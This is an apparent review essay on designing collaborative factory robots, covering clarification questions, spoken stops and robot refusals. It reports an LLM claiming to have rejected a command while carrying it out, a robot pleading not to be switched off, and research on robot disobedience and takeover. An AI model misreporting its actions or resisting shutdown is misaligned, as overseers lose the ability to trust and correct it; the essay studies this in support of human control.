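He and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding when to ask, using ten simulated people over five to nine days. Robots that could ask generally identified both intents and tasks better than robots that couldn't, especially in the more open-ended tasks. Asking more didn't reliably lead to better help. A version that prompted the language model with two worked examples asked the most and did well on tasks, but was weaker on intents. Two trained versions, ASK-RL and ASK-L2D, best balanced accuracy against the number of questions. They often asked many questions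 early on and fewer as they learned about the person.

ASK-L2D follows the expected-cost rule. It asks when its score for asking exceeds the cost of a question divided by the cost of an error. ASK-RL, the main version, learns from these rewards, where c is the cost of a question:

| | The robot's guess was wrong | The robot's guess was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It asked | 1 − c | −c |
| It didn't ask | −1 | 1 |

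These rewards favor acting alone more than they first appear to. If p is the chance that the guess is wrong, the average reward is p − c for asking and 1 − 2p for not asking. Taking each decision separately, the robot should therefore ask only when p is more than (1 + c) ÷ 3. Even with no penalty for questions, that means asking only when the guess has more than a one in three chance of being wrong. That may suit a robot choosing which cup to fetch, but a cobot with these rewards would not ask about the 600-second mistake when its chance was 1%, even though the question was worth asking then.

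The paper's summary measure also favors robots that ask fewer questions. It divides accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 80% of the time and asks a question every second step scores 0.8 ÷ 1.5 = 0.53. A robot that is right only 60% of the time but never asks scores higher, at 0.60.

The experiment may also overstate the benefit of asking, because the simulated people always gave correct answers and never grew tired or careless. It is reasonable evidence that well-chosen questions supply missing information, but it doesn't show how many questions a real person will put up with.

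A question budget can undermine the assembler's final say. If the robot uses its last question at two o'clock, it must guess for the rest of the shift, however much depends on the answer. It would be safer for the robot to wait, or leave the step to the assembler, once the budget runs out. Similarly, Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking the user for approval if its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Questions that a fixed rule requires shouldn't count against the budget.

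### Questions that imply a yes

Some questions do harm even when the robot is uncertain and the person has time to answer. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, accept that asking is usually much less trouble than correcting a wrong physical action. But they point out that a clarification question implies that the robot is willing to act on at least one of the possible answers.

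In an online study, 58 people watched videos of a humanoid robot. In one version, a man tells the robot to knock over "the computer", and it asks whether he means the one on the left or the one on the right. In the other, he asks it to inspect the computer, and it asks the same kind of question. People who saw the first version became more inclined to think that knocking over a computer was permissible, and that the robot considered it permissible. Both shifts were about one standard deviation larger than in the other group, which is a large effect.

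Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the man's request, not the robot's question, could have caused the shift, because only one group heard him ask for damage. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020), their follow-up, largely deals with this problem. All 80 participants saw a person ask the robot to steal "the cash box". The robot asked one group which of two cash boxes the person meant, and told the other that it couldn't steal either because stealing was forbidden. The second group found the theft less permissible and thought the robot did too, though the evidence was much stronger for what they thought the robot believed. The groups might have differed because the refusal strengthened the norm against stealing, not because the question weakened it. Both experiments also measured opinions, not behavior.

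Before asking a question, the robot should simulate each interpretation of the instruction and discard those that are forbidden or impossible. If several remain, it asks only about those. If none remain, it explains why it can't comply. If one remains, it states its assumption and starts. For example, if the robot is told to get "the vase" but may not touch the fragile one, it says that it will get the plastic one and does so.

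Suppose a factory assembler tells a cobot to take the guard off the test rig while two rigs are running. Asking "The left rig or the right rig?" would suggest to a trainee that removing a guard from a running machine is normal. If the cobot checked both interpretations first, it would instead say that both guards have to stay on until the rigs stop.

Starting on the single remaining interpretation is less suitable for a cobot, because the robot may not have seen a third vase, or the person may want no vase if they can't have the fragile one. Jackson and Williams had the robot start at once because waiting would slow down people acting in good faith, but they suggest requiring confirmation where a wrong assumption could have serious consequences. The check also works only if someone has told the robot what is forbidden, and a vague order such as "Take the thing to the place" could have too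 many interpretations to simulate.

### When a confident robot still has to ask

A robot may need to ask because it doesn't know something, or because the decision belongs to someone else. A surgeon who is certain that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask, because predicting consent doesn't give the surgeon permission. Similarly, if a cobot acts on its predictions of what an assembler would choose, the assembler hasn't made the decision, even if every prediction is correct.

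| | The robot is sure | The robot is unsure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot may decide | It acts | It asks if a mistake would cost more than the question |
| The person decides | "Ready to turn the housing. Shall I?" | "Which way should I turn the housing, and shall I do it now?" |

Methods based on uncertainty miss the lower left cell. If the robot is 99.9% sure that the assembler wants the housing turned, only one option passes KnowNo's threshold and the expected loss of time is tiny, so the robot doesn't ask under either method. Better models make this more common, so if people had the final say only when the robot was in doubt, they would gradually lose it.

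PACT's rewards have the same gap because they penalize any question whose answer the robot had already guessed. Such a question is still necessary when the decision belongs to the assembler.

Designers also have to decide what the robot may do when several options would be acceptable. Ren and colleagues want the set of options the robot keeps to contain at least one acceptable option, but not necessarily all of them. If someone wants a soda and either brand would do, but only the Coke passes the threshold, the robot brings it without asking. Yuan and colleagues calibrate their system to keep all the suitable options, which leads the robot to ask for a preference. Not asking is less bother when the choice is a drink, but asking is better for something like the height of the housing, where the assembler has to work with the result all day.

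A cobot could combine these methods in the following order:

1. Discard interpretations that are forbidden or impossible.
2. If the action is one that the person must approve each time, ask, however confident the robot is.
3. Otherwise, ask only if the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of the question.

The second check has to come before the third, or a confident robot would calculate that it didn't need to ask. A standing permission can satisfy the second check for low-risk actions, so the robot needn't ask every time it fetches something.

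When the decision belongs to the person, their refusal also has to cover more than the exact movement proposed. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, an interviewee described refusing several of a software agent's requests, but the agent continued by another method. If a person tells a cobot not to turn the housing clockwise, it shouldn't turn it counterclockwise instead. The paper also suggests having permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. A cobot could add "I can't undo this" to its request before forcing a crooked cover.

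These required questions can also wear people out. At 40 pumps a day and two questions per pump, the assembler would hear 80 questions a day, enough for approval to become a habit. Changing the work may help more than changing the questions. If the arm turns each housing before bringing it within the assembler's reach, no hands are near it and the robot doesn't need to ask before turning it.

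## Stopping and correcting the robot during a motion

Some mistakes appear only once the robot's arm is moving. The robot may pick the right housing but bring it in too high, and an assembler with both hands full will probably try to stop or redirect it by speaking.

### From the word to a standstill

When someone says "stop", the software has to detect a voice, determine that the speaker has finished, turn the sound into text, interpret the text and send a command to the arm before the arm begins to brake. A stop button sends its signal directly.

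The delays below are illustrative and assume an arm moving at 250 mm per second, the top speed that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, gives for a robot while a worker is programming it by hand.

| Stage | Spoken stop | Button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saying the word | 0.4 s | None |
| Waiting to see whether the speaker has finished | 0.5 s | None |
| Turning the sound into text | 0.3 s | None |
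| Interpreting the text | 0.2 s | None |
| Sending the command to the arm | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Total delay before braking | 1.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Travel before braking | 375 mm | 25 mm |
| Travel while braking | 50 mm | 50 mm |

The last row applies if the arm slows evenly to a halt in 0.4 seconds, the reference time that *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) uses for stopping a robot by cutting its power.

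Measured delays are often longer than 1.5 seconds. *Co-speech gestures for human-robot collaboration* (2023) reports an average of about 1.9 seconds between a spoken command and the recognized text, including a half-second wait for natural pauses. At 250 mm per second, the arm would travel about 475 mm before any software interpreted the word. *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025) measured another 1.2 to 1.3 seconds for the language model alone. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus gave four language models written commands for a humanoid robot, and median response times ranged from 1.3 to 5.9 seconds. These times include sensor checks that a simple stop wouldn't need, and newer models may be faster.

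A designer can save time by having the software listen for the stop word separately. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a robot arm whose planner receives an ordinary command only if it ends with "execute", while "STOP" works by itself. The system detected "STOP" in every trial, though with only three participants. Audio processing can also add delay. The cobot in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) sends audio to its recognizer in one-second chunks, so a word at the start of a chunk can wait most of a second before recognition begins. The system recognized 94% of commands. If that rate applied to "stop", about one stop command in 17 would go unrecognized.

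*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs two copies of a model so that one can listen while the other controls the robot. When a person tells the robot to stop, the listening copy generates a code that halts the motion. This worked in all 30 trials, but with so few trials the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, and the paper doesn't give the time the robot took to stop.

### Why the robot still needs a button

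A spoken stop is worth having as well as a button, because the button isn't always quicker in practice. An assembler who has to put down a screwdriver and reach across the bench could lose the 1.4 seconds that the button saves, and someone with a trapped hand may not be able to reach it at all.

Telling a conversational robot to stop can't replace a safety-rated stop, because safety depends on the slowest responses as well as the typical ones. In Bajrami and colleagues' test, one model took 13 seconds or more for the slowest 5% of commands. In 13 seconds, an arm moving at 250 mm per second would cover 3.25 meters, farther than most cobot arms can reach.

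The spoken stop may also depend on the same software that caused the wrong movement. Bajrami and colleagues gave the models written safety rules, such as not moving when a person is closer than half a meter. Over five sessions of 100 commands each, Gemini 2.5 Flash had no violations, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 4, GPT-4o-mini had 19 and a small local model had 156. In one case, GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected a command while carrying it out at the full requested speed. In an early run, Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its response, which left the robot unresponsive.

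These are older, mostly small models, and current ones would probably do better, but a low violation count can't show that the next command will be safe. The researchers recommend that separate, predictable monitors on the robot enforce time-critical limits, and that the language model handle only decisions that can wait for a turn of conversation.

### What the standards cover

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the tool and workpiece. The 2025 edition of Part 2 incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots sharing a workspace (ISO, 2025). ISO still lists that specification as published but due for revision.

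The standard has three kinds of stop and two methods of protecting people who work close to a moving robot. It also covers hand-guided control, where the worker steers the arm directly.

| Function | What triggers it | What the arm does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency stop | A person, usually with a red button | Halts until someone resets it |
| Protective stop | A safeguard, such as a scanner that detects a person | Halts |
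| Normal stop | A person or program, in everyday use | Halts in a controlled way |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Sensors that detect people nearby | Slows as someone approaches and stops before contact |
| Power and force limiting | Active throughout the motion | Keeps any contact too gentle to injure |

IBF Solutions, a safety consultancy, says the normal stop is meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop and should not accidentally release the load. A spoken "stop" seems to fit as a normal stop, a convenient way to halt the arm when nobody's safety depends on it.

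Speed and separation monitoring needs a fast stop because the person is often moving too. Suppose a colleague walks toward the arm at 1.6 meters per second, and a sensor triggers a stop with the same delays as the button. The colleague covers 800 mm before the arm is still, and the arm covers 75 mm, so the sensor must react when the two are at least 875 mm apart, plus a margin for measurement error. With the delays of a spoken stop, that distance would be almost 3.5 meters.

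The assembler's hands are always close at the pump bench, so a system that stopped whenever a person was near would never let the arm hold a housing during screwdriving. That step needs power and force limiting. OSHA's manual, based on earlier editions of the standards, explains that the limits depend on whether the body part can move away or is trapped against something. A blow that barely hurts a free hand could injure one pressed against the fixture.

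The contents list of ISO 10218-2:2025 has headings for stops, enabling devices and control stations, but none for voice or speech. The chapters on controls and stopping in the final draft of Part 1 (ISO, 2024) have no such heading either, though both standards may still mention voice within a clause. A voice command used as a safety function would presumably have to meet the same performance requirements as other safety functions, and a recognizer that misses one command in 17 is very unlikely to meet them.

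### When standing still is dangerous

Stopping the robot can itself cause an injury. Some grippers may drop their load if the arm loses power, and an arm that freezes in place may keep a finger trapped. For each stage of the job, designers therefore need to choose a safe holding state, meaning what the robot should keep doing after it stops moving.

| Situation | Danger if power is cut | Danger if the arm freezes | Safer response |
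| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying a housing | The housing may fall | Usually small | Stop and keep the grip |
| A finger is caught under the housing | The load may rest on the finger | The finger stays trapped | Stop pushing and let someone move the arm away |
| Supporting a person's forearm | The forearm may drop | The person may be stuck in a painful position | Keep supporting it, then lower it slowly on request |

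For the first case, engineers can use a monitored standstill. The motors keep their power and hold the arm in position, and a safety function triggers an immediate stop if the arm moves. With this method, the 2022 vision-based system stopped in less than the 0.4-second reference time for cutting the power. For the trapped finger, ISO 10218 also has a section on moving the arm without drive power, but this helps only if the people at the bench know how to do it.

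Robots that support a limb may need a different standard. Part 2 of the ISO standard doesn't cover healthcare, aids for physically impaired people, or lifting or transporting people. A care provider therefore can't assume that an arm designed for a factory under this standard is safe for bathing someone.

The designer must also decide what restarts the robot after a stop. OSHA describes systems that restart automatically once everyone has left the area. This is convenient after a sensor has detected a passer-by, but after an assembler says "stop", the arm should wait until the assembler releases it. In the system that halts on "STOP", the release word is "OKAY", a common word in conversation. Someone who asks "Okay, what happened?" while checking their finger could restart the arm. The robot could also restart itself by answering "Okay, stopping" close to the microphone. A separate restart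 button would be safer.

### Turning a remark into a different motion

Often the assembler wants the arm to keep moving, but differently. "A little lower" adjusts a motion that is otherwise right, while "not that one" changes the motion's goal.

Many systems accept a new instruction only between steps. *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026) describes a robot whose software adds a person's remarks to the model's input before its next decision. The remarks changed which way the robot moved, how much room it left around objects, which arm it used and the order of its actions. But if the next decision comes only after the arm has crossed the workbench, a correction such as "not that one" will take effect too late to stop the movement.

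A robot running the VITA-E model switched tasks during a motion in 28 of 30 trials. In the other two, Liu and colleagues found that the model had treated the new instruction as conversation, so the robot replied but continued its original task. An assembler who heard the reply could easily think the robot had obeyed.

A robot that understands a correction may still struggle to act on it, because its control model may never have learned to start the right task from halfway through the wrong one. *RoboThink* (2026) addresses this by having the robot retrace its movements before following the corrected instruction. In a simulated test where the person had mixed up the two objects in the original instruction, retracing raised the success rate from 52% to 88%.

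Some control models react to a correction without following it. In one of *RoboThink*'s tests, another model made the same change to its motion whether the feedback described a drift in one direction or the other. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tests for this problem by reversing every part of a correction, including direction, timing and where to grip. A factory could run a similar test by saying "lower" in one trial and "higher" in the next.

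Precise corrections are easier to check. *OVITA* (Maurya, 2025) describes a system that can adapt a planned path to remarks such as "Go left by 0.3". An assembly worker could say "two centimeters lower" and see whether the arm moved that far.

A correction may also affect later movements. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes software that uses corrections to change which features of a task the robot treats as important. This could save the assembler from repeating the same remark at every pump, but the robot may generalize too far. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a jammed connector. An adjustment that works when the cause is resistance shouldn't be reused when the cause is misalignment. "A little lower" may suit one assembler but not a taller one on the next shift. The robot could ask "Just this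 one?" once the arm is still.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), another survey, describes research in which language feedback updates a robot's safety constraints while it works. A person could use this to tell the robot, "Stay away from my left hand." But it would be dangerous if "hurry up" could shrink the protected area, so spoken remarks should be able to tighten safety-rated limits but never loosen them.

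People's corrections can also be wrong. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes treating a correction as a hypothesis until the robot has evidence for or against it. This makes sense for a factual claim such as "the clamp is closed", because the arm might release a loose housing if the claim is false. But the robot should halt on "stop" without checking anything first, because "stop" makes no factual claim.

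### A robot that answers while it moves

In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested spoken correction on robots that touch people. Their system, BRIDGE, represents a planned motion as a series of points, each with a position, speed and force. A language model turns a remark into multipliers for these values. "Go slower" halves the speed by default, "press harder" doubles the force, and words such as "slightly" or "much" change the amount, up to a factor of about three.

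A correction can also apply mainly near one part of the body. If k is the multiplier and d is the distance from that part, the force or speed increases by a factor of:

1 + (k − 1) × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

The researchers set σ to 7 cm. If someone says "press harder near my wrist" and k is 2, the force doubles at the wrist, and the increase fades gradually along the arm to about 61% at 7 cm and 14% at 14 cm.

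Eighteen people aged 74 to 90 tried the system, nearly all of them with no experience of autonomous robots. They directed a scratching tool to a marked spot on their forearm, changed how fast the robot fed them applesauce, and adjusted how hard it wiped their arm with a dry cloth. Each person did each task in three conditions, for nine trials per person.

| Condition | Changes its motion? | Answers the person? |
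| --- | --- | --- |
| BRIDGE | Yes | Yes |
| Silent version | Yes | No |
| Baseline | No, it pauses and then continues as before | No |

People moved the scratching tool to the target and made the feeding motion three to four times faster. They felt much more in control with BRIDGE and the silent version than with the baseline. The spoken answers didn't significantly affect how in control people felt, but they made the robot seem more interactive, gave people more confidence that it had understood them and made changes easier to notice. BRIDGE answered 17% of remarks with a clarification question. All participants preferred BRIDGE to the other versions, although one said its reassurances could become "annoying" in long-term use.

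The most important result for final say came from the wiping task, where people reported a high degree of success even with the baseline, which never changed the force. Some said they had felt the changes they asked for. A person can therefore believe they are controlling the robot when it is not responding to them. Spoken confirmation only partly solves this, because BRIDGE's language model generates "I'm decreasing the pressure by half" while planning the change. A display of the measured force would show whether the pressure had fallen.

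On average, the changed motion began 1.7 seconds after the person stopped speaking. The robot kept moving until the speech service had delivered the complete remark, then paused while the software worked out the change. At its top speed of 100 mm per second, the robot could travel 30 cm during a three-second sentence.

BRIDGE's responses also depend heavily on how its designers interpret ordinary words. Its language model is instructed to treat "stop" as a request to halt, but "stop here" as a change of position. It is also instructed to ask a question after "This doesn't feel good", but to ignore "I'm sore" as irrelevant. If a person said "I'm sore" during the wiping, the robot would therefore pause briefly and then go on pressing as before. It would be safer for the robot to stay paused after any remark that might express pain and ask what the person wants. Wang and colleagues designed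 BRIDGE for people who stay still, so it would need further work before it could be used at a workbench.

### Voices the robot misses

A spoken stop command works less well for some people than for others. Non-native English speakers in the 2023 study sometimes had to speak more clearly for the system to recognize their commands. This is dangerous when a worker's hand is caught, because frightened people can't easily control their pronunciation. Someone who stammers, has slurred speech after a stroke or has lost their voice may be unable to say the stop word reliably. Workers should be able to record their own stop words and test them in the workshop, but they also need a button, pedal or other control that doesn't depend on speech.

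Li and colleagues' assistant Max made far more errors in a noisy workshop than in an office, and a grinder could drown out the word "stop" entirely. A more sensitive recognizer would catch more real stop commands, but it would also mistake more remarks meant for somebody else for commands. A false stop usually delays the work by only a few seconds, so the software should accept many more false alarms for "stop" than for "go".

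The robot must also keep listening while it talks. VITA-E let people interrupt its speech in all 30 trials. But if the arm is moving while the robot explains something, "stop" could mean "stop talking" or "stop moving". The robot should do both, since it can easily resume the explanation.

Software can start processing a remark before the speaker has finished, which *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026) calls incremental speech recognition. A cobot could use it to slow down at the first sound of a voice, then stop or continue once it had recognized the words. In a busy workshop, though, it might slow down for every conversation. People also adapt to a robot that is always listening. In recorded conversations analyzed in *Everything Counts* (2025), a bystander kept quiet while someone else addressed a robot, and people spoke more loudly and slowly to the robot than to each other.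 If assemblers fell silent near a cobot to avoid triggering it, they might also warn one another less often.

### What "go back" can restore

"Go back" can mean restoring a setting, retracing a movement or repairing its effects, and a robot may be able to do only the first. When someone tells BRIDGE to undo a doubling of the force, it halves the force for the rest of the motion, but it can't undo the pressure the person has already felt. BRIDGE also stores only the latest exchange, so it may not be able to return to an earlier setting.

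A robot that retraces a movement may hit someone who has entered the path since the arm passed. For example, an assembler may have reached into the space behind a housing that the arm has just carried past. The robot should check that the path back is still clear and move slowly, as it would for a new movement.

Research on correction can make mistakes look easier to reverse than they are. *Language Movement Primitives* (2026) describes a robot that improves its motion using feedback such as "too high, you missed the sponge". The scene is reset before each new attempt. A factory can put a sponge back, but it can't undo a stripped thread this way, and replacing the housing takes time and money.

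The robot can pause partway through an action that nobody can undo, as well as asking before it starts. When driving a screw, it could make the first two turns slowly and wait while the assembler checks that the cover is straight. If the assembler says "go back" then, the robot only has to unscrew two turns, but once the screw is at full torque, the pump may have to be scrapped.

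## Robot refusals, persuasion and social pressure

If an assembler tells a robot to finish tightening a screw and the robot's camera shows that the cover is still crooked, the robot should say so before it ruins the thread. But the robot may be wrong, because the assembler may have felt the cover drop into place where the camera can't see. Whether the robot may refuse or only comment depends on why it disagrees.

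| Why the robot disagrees | What it might say | Who decides what happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It can't do the step | "That housing is too heavy for my gripper." | The assembler, among the ways that remain |
| Someone could get hurt | "There's a hand in the fixture, so I'm not lowering the housing." | A fixed rule, until the hand is clear |
| Its planner rates another way higher | "Fitting the gasket first would save a step." | The assembler |
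| It needs the person to do something | "Could you hold the cover?" | The assembler, who needs no reason to say no |

When a robot refuses a request, its wording has to match the reason. If it says "I can't" when its planner only rates another order of steps as faster, the assembler loses the choice to keep the requested order and doesn't know it was possible.

### Five checks before accepting an order

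Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions a robot should check before accepting an order. The examples here apply them to the pump bench.

| Condition | A refusal at the pump bench |
| --- | --- |
| Does the robot know how to do it? | "I have no program for this cover." |
| Is it physically able to? | "The top shelf is out of my reach." |
| Can it do it right now? | "I'm still holding the last housing." |
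| Does its role oblige it to obey this person? | "Only the line lead can change the order of the pumps." |
| Would it break a rule? | "Both guards have to stay on until the rigs stop." |

The software handles the last two conditions with a logical rule. The robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to and nothing permits it to decline. Danger is one ground for declining, and the rule defines it as any possible harm to anyone, including the robot. Taken literally, this definition would stop work at the pump bench, because almost any movement of a 3 kg housing could hurt someone. A factory would need a narrower definition, such as a hand within a set distance.

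In the paper's demonstration, a person tells a small humanoid robot to walk forward off the edge of a surface. The robot refuses because its sonar detects no support ahead, and when the person repeats the order, it objects that walking is unsafe. It obeys after the person promises to catch it. This is a good way to handle a disagreement, because the robot gives a reason and the person answers with a fact it didn't have.

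However, the robot accepts the promise without checking it. That is acceptable when the only risk is that the robot falls, but if an assembler says "her hand is clear", the arm should also check its sensors before it lowers the housing. Briggs and Scheutz presented the dialogue as a proof of concept and had not yet evaluated the system with users.

### Offering an alternative

A robot that only refuses leaves the person to work out what to do instead. Ferrari, Benzi and Secchi (2022), in *Bidirectional Communication Control for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a system that looks for an alternative before refusing. It simulates each requested motion before the arm moves, treating the robot's limits as mathematical constraints. If the simulation fails, the system runs it again with some limits relaxed and measures how far each must be relaxed. It never relaxes strict limits, such as how far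 a joint can turn. If the second simulation succeeds, the robot explains the problem and proposes the relaxed version, which the person can accept or reject. Otherwise, it only explains the problem.

Suppose the arm normally keeps 20 cm away from obstacles, and someone has left a toolbox 15 cm from the only path to the rack. The robot could say, "The toolbox is in the way. I can pass 15 cm from it, slowly. Shall I?" The assembler might agree or move the toolbox instead.

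Ferrari and colleagues tested this system with 12 members of their laboratory. An assembly job took 96 seconds on average with it and 115 with a robot that didn't discuss problems. The 19-second gap depends partly on a number the researchers chose, because whenever the second robot stood still without explanation, they added a penalty of 1.5 times the average duration of the failed task. The test also can't show whether offering alternatives helped more than a plain explanation would have, because the second robot offered neither.

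The method's constraints can include the distance a robot keeps from a person as well as from a toolbox. In a factory, the robot should never offer to reduce its distance from a person, because an assembler who is behind on the day's target might accept, and a colleague standing nearby would have no say.

### Which refusals a person may overrule

A robot can be wrong to refuse, so people need a way to override at least some refusals. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should always give reasons for refusing, and they propose which reasons a user may overrule.

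| Reason for refusing | May the user overrule it? |
| --- | --- |
| The task isn't feasible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Efficiency | In an emergency |

The paper is right to treat danger to others strictly, because a bystander hasn't agreed to the risk. Danger to the user is harder, and the paper is inconsistent about it. The table allows an override, but elsewhere the paper says the user should have no choice where obeying would directly cause serious harm to them or someone else. Its example is a robot guide dog that refuses to cross because a driver is running a red light. At the pump bench, an assembler could reasonably accept the risk of a scraped knuckle, but they shouldn't be able to override the safety-rated limits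 on speed and force, particularly when they're under pressure to meet a production target.

The last row gives the robot more power than a cobot should have. Efficiency here covers cases where the robot has something more important to do or another machine is due to do the job. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that leaves a spill because another robot is scheduled to clean that floor. At the bench, this rule would let an assembler overrule the robot about their own safety but not about the order of the screws. If the robot has a better plan, it should suggest it, but if the assembler says no, it should do the step their way.

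To override an ethical or legal objection, the user must understand which norm the machine would break and accept liability. This may deter careless orders, but it doesn't protect the victims. In another of the paper's examples, someone asks an assistant to send phishing emails, which would harm the recipients even if the sender accepted the blame. A factory robot that asked an assembler to accept liability would also pressure the person with the least control over how the work is set up.

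Checking every order against all these reasons would slow the work down. The paper suggests that designers could give the machine a fixed list of orders to refuse, set thresholds that trigger a check, or let it learn when to check. One of its examples is a car that stops handing over control at night after human drivers have had too many accidents. A cobot could start refusing a trainee's orders after two covers end up crooked, and the trainee might never find out why. A fixed list is less flexible, but assemblers can read it and argue about it before work starts.

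### Refusing to act and taking over

There is a serious case for robots that disobey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) formally analyzes the trade-offs of obedience and concludes that a blindly obedient robot cannot do better than the person commanding it. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates should sometimes override instructions, as guide dogs do. In the model Mirsky uses, the machine keeps a standing goal, such as the person's safety. It interprets the goal of the immediate order, infers the plan behind it, and checks whether the plan conflicts with either goal. If it does, the machine can propose an alternative, ask a question or override the order.

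A robot that infers a person's plan can object earlier. A guide robot could find the next turn safe but predict that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage. If it suggests another route right away, it helps the handler reach the same destination. Similarly, a cobot could mention a missing gasket when the assembler reaches for the cover, instead of later refusing to drive the fourth screw.

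Mirsky places two kinds of disobedience on one scale of autonomy. A guide dog that won't step into the road is at level 2, and one that briefly takes control to pull its handler away from an obstacle is at level 3. This difference matters more for final say than one step on a scale suggests. If the arm refuses to press on a crooked cover, the assembler can still press it by hand. If the arm lifts the cover off after being told to leave it, it overrides the assembler's decision. A mistaken takeover can also injure someone, whereas a mistaken refusal usually delays the work.

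The distinction fails in some cases, because doing nothing can also harm people. A robot arm that has pinned someone's finger and refuses to lift hurts them by staying still. Mirsky also describes a surgical robot that pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding. This looks like a refusal, but it stops the surgeon from using the instrument when they may need it most.

A more reliable test is whether the person can still continue the task without the robot and get free of it. A refusal that leaves both possible is compatible with the person having final say, at least when the refusal concerns the robot's own movement. By this standard, a cobot should never refuse an order to stop, and it should refuse to release someone only if releasing them would hurt them more than holding them. It may move without being asked in a few cases that people have agreed on beforehand, such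 as backing away from a hand.

Mirsky would start with settings where the machine and its teammates have the same objectives, and would leave ultimate control with the human designers, who set the thresholds for emergency action. Neither this approach nor Miller's requirement of human control gives the assembler the final say.

### When a robot pleads

An assembler may have the right to overrule the robot but still find it hard to do. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with a small humanoid robot. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared.

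| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who left it on | 13 of 43 | 1 of 42 |
| Average hesitation of those who switched it off | 10.0 s | 4.7 s |

Some who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others said they did so because they had the choice, or because they were afraid of doing something wrong. Participants had no urgent reason to switch the robot off, so the experiment doesn't show that people would hesitate in an emergency. If they did, the extra 5.3 seconds would be dangerous, because an arm moving at 250 mm per second would travel about 1.3 meters in that time.

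A cobot that talks only about work could have the same effect. People hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when a strictly businesslike robot suddenly pleaded, compared with 6.2 seconds when a chatty robot did. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with people's impression of the robot. But times in the businesslike group varied widely, so a few very slow people may account for much of the difference.

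*Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, reviews a related series of experiments. People told a robot to knock over towers of soda cans, including a red one they had seen it finish building. The robot protested about the red tower, showed distress if they insisted, and gave in after three repeated requests. Roughly a third to a half of the participants ended the task before the robot gave in. The effect also appeared with a robot that wasn't humanlike and with written protests, so a cobot arm with a screen could probably produce it too.

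The experiments show that a robot's protest can change what people do even when the robot has no good reason to protest, as there was nothing wrong with knocking over a stack of cans. The review describes this influence as encouraging, since a robot might talk people out of doing wrong, but it also makes protest a poor way to help people judge whether an order is wrong.

The strength of a refusal also matters. In another experiment in the review, 58 people watched videos in which someone asked a robot for a hint in a board game or asked it to look for money in another player's wallet. The robot either questioned the request gently or said outright that it was wrong. Viewers thought the rebuke was too harsh for the hint, and they liked the robot less for it. There was weaker evidence that they thought the gentle question was too mild for the wallet request. A cobot that lectured assemblers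 about minor shortcuts would annoy them. But if asked to remove a guard from a running machine, it should refuse plainly, especially since a question could imply that it was willing.

### Small talk and the urge to answer

Friendly conversation can also put pressure on people. In *You Might Like It* (Pineda, Mahmood and colleagues, 2023), 20 people built structures from plastic pipes while a robot arm fetched the parts and asked about travel, films and sports. An experimenter controlled what it said. Eighteen people answered its first question, and four stopped working for at least two seconds. One participant said, "if something's talking to me, I feel like I typically talk back." Another told the robot to shut up when it asked about the coolest place they had been after they had said they didn't like to travel.

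*See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025) compared a robot arm that used a language model to make small talk with one that spoke only about the task. Each version had 29 participants. Everyone answered the chatty robot, and they reported much more rapport with it. They also took longer to finish, mostly because they spent more time idle. Boredom and willingness to work with the robot again did not differ significantly. On average, people spent an estimated 1.6 minutes on social talk and 0.7 minutes asking for parts.

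Some participants felt an "obligation" to respond to the robot. One wanted to finish the job but kept answering, and another felt bad about stopping the robot after the task was done. The design made this more likely because the robot always left the person to end the conversation, and 838 of its 906 social remarks were questions, about 29 per participant.

Feeling rude for ignoring a question about holidays does little harm, but the same feeling could make it harder to reject a proposal about the work. Neither study tested this, though some indirect evidence supports it. *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* cites research by Winkle and colleagues in which a robot was more persuasive when it showed goodwill and similarity to the user. *Influence of collaborative customer service by service robots and clerks in bakery* cites similar findings for emotional language.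 But people can also ignore robots easily. The first paper describes a robot that scolded pedestrians for using their phones while walking, and many paid no attention.

### Losing an argument to a robot

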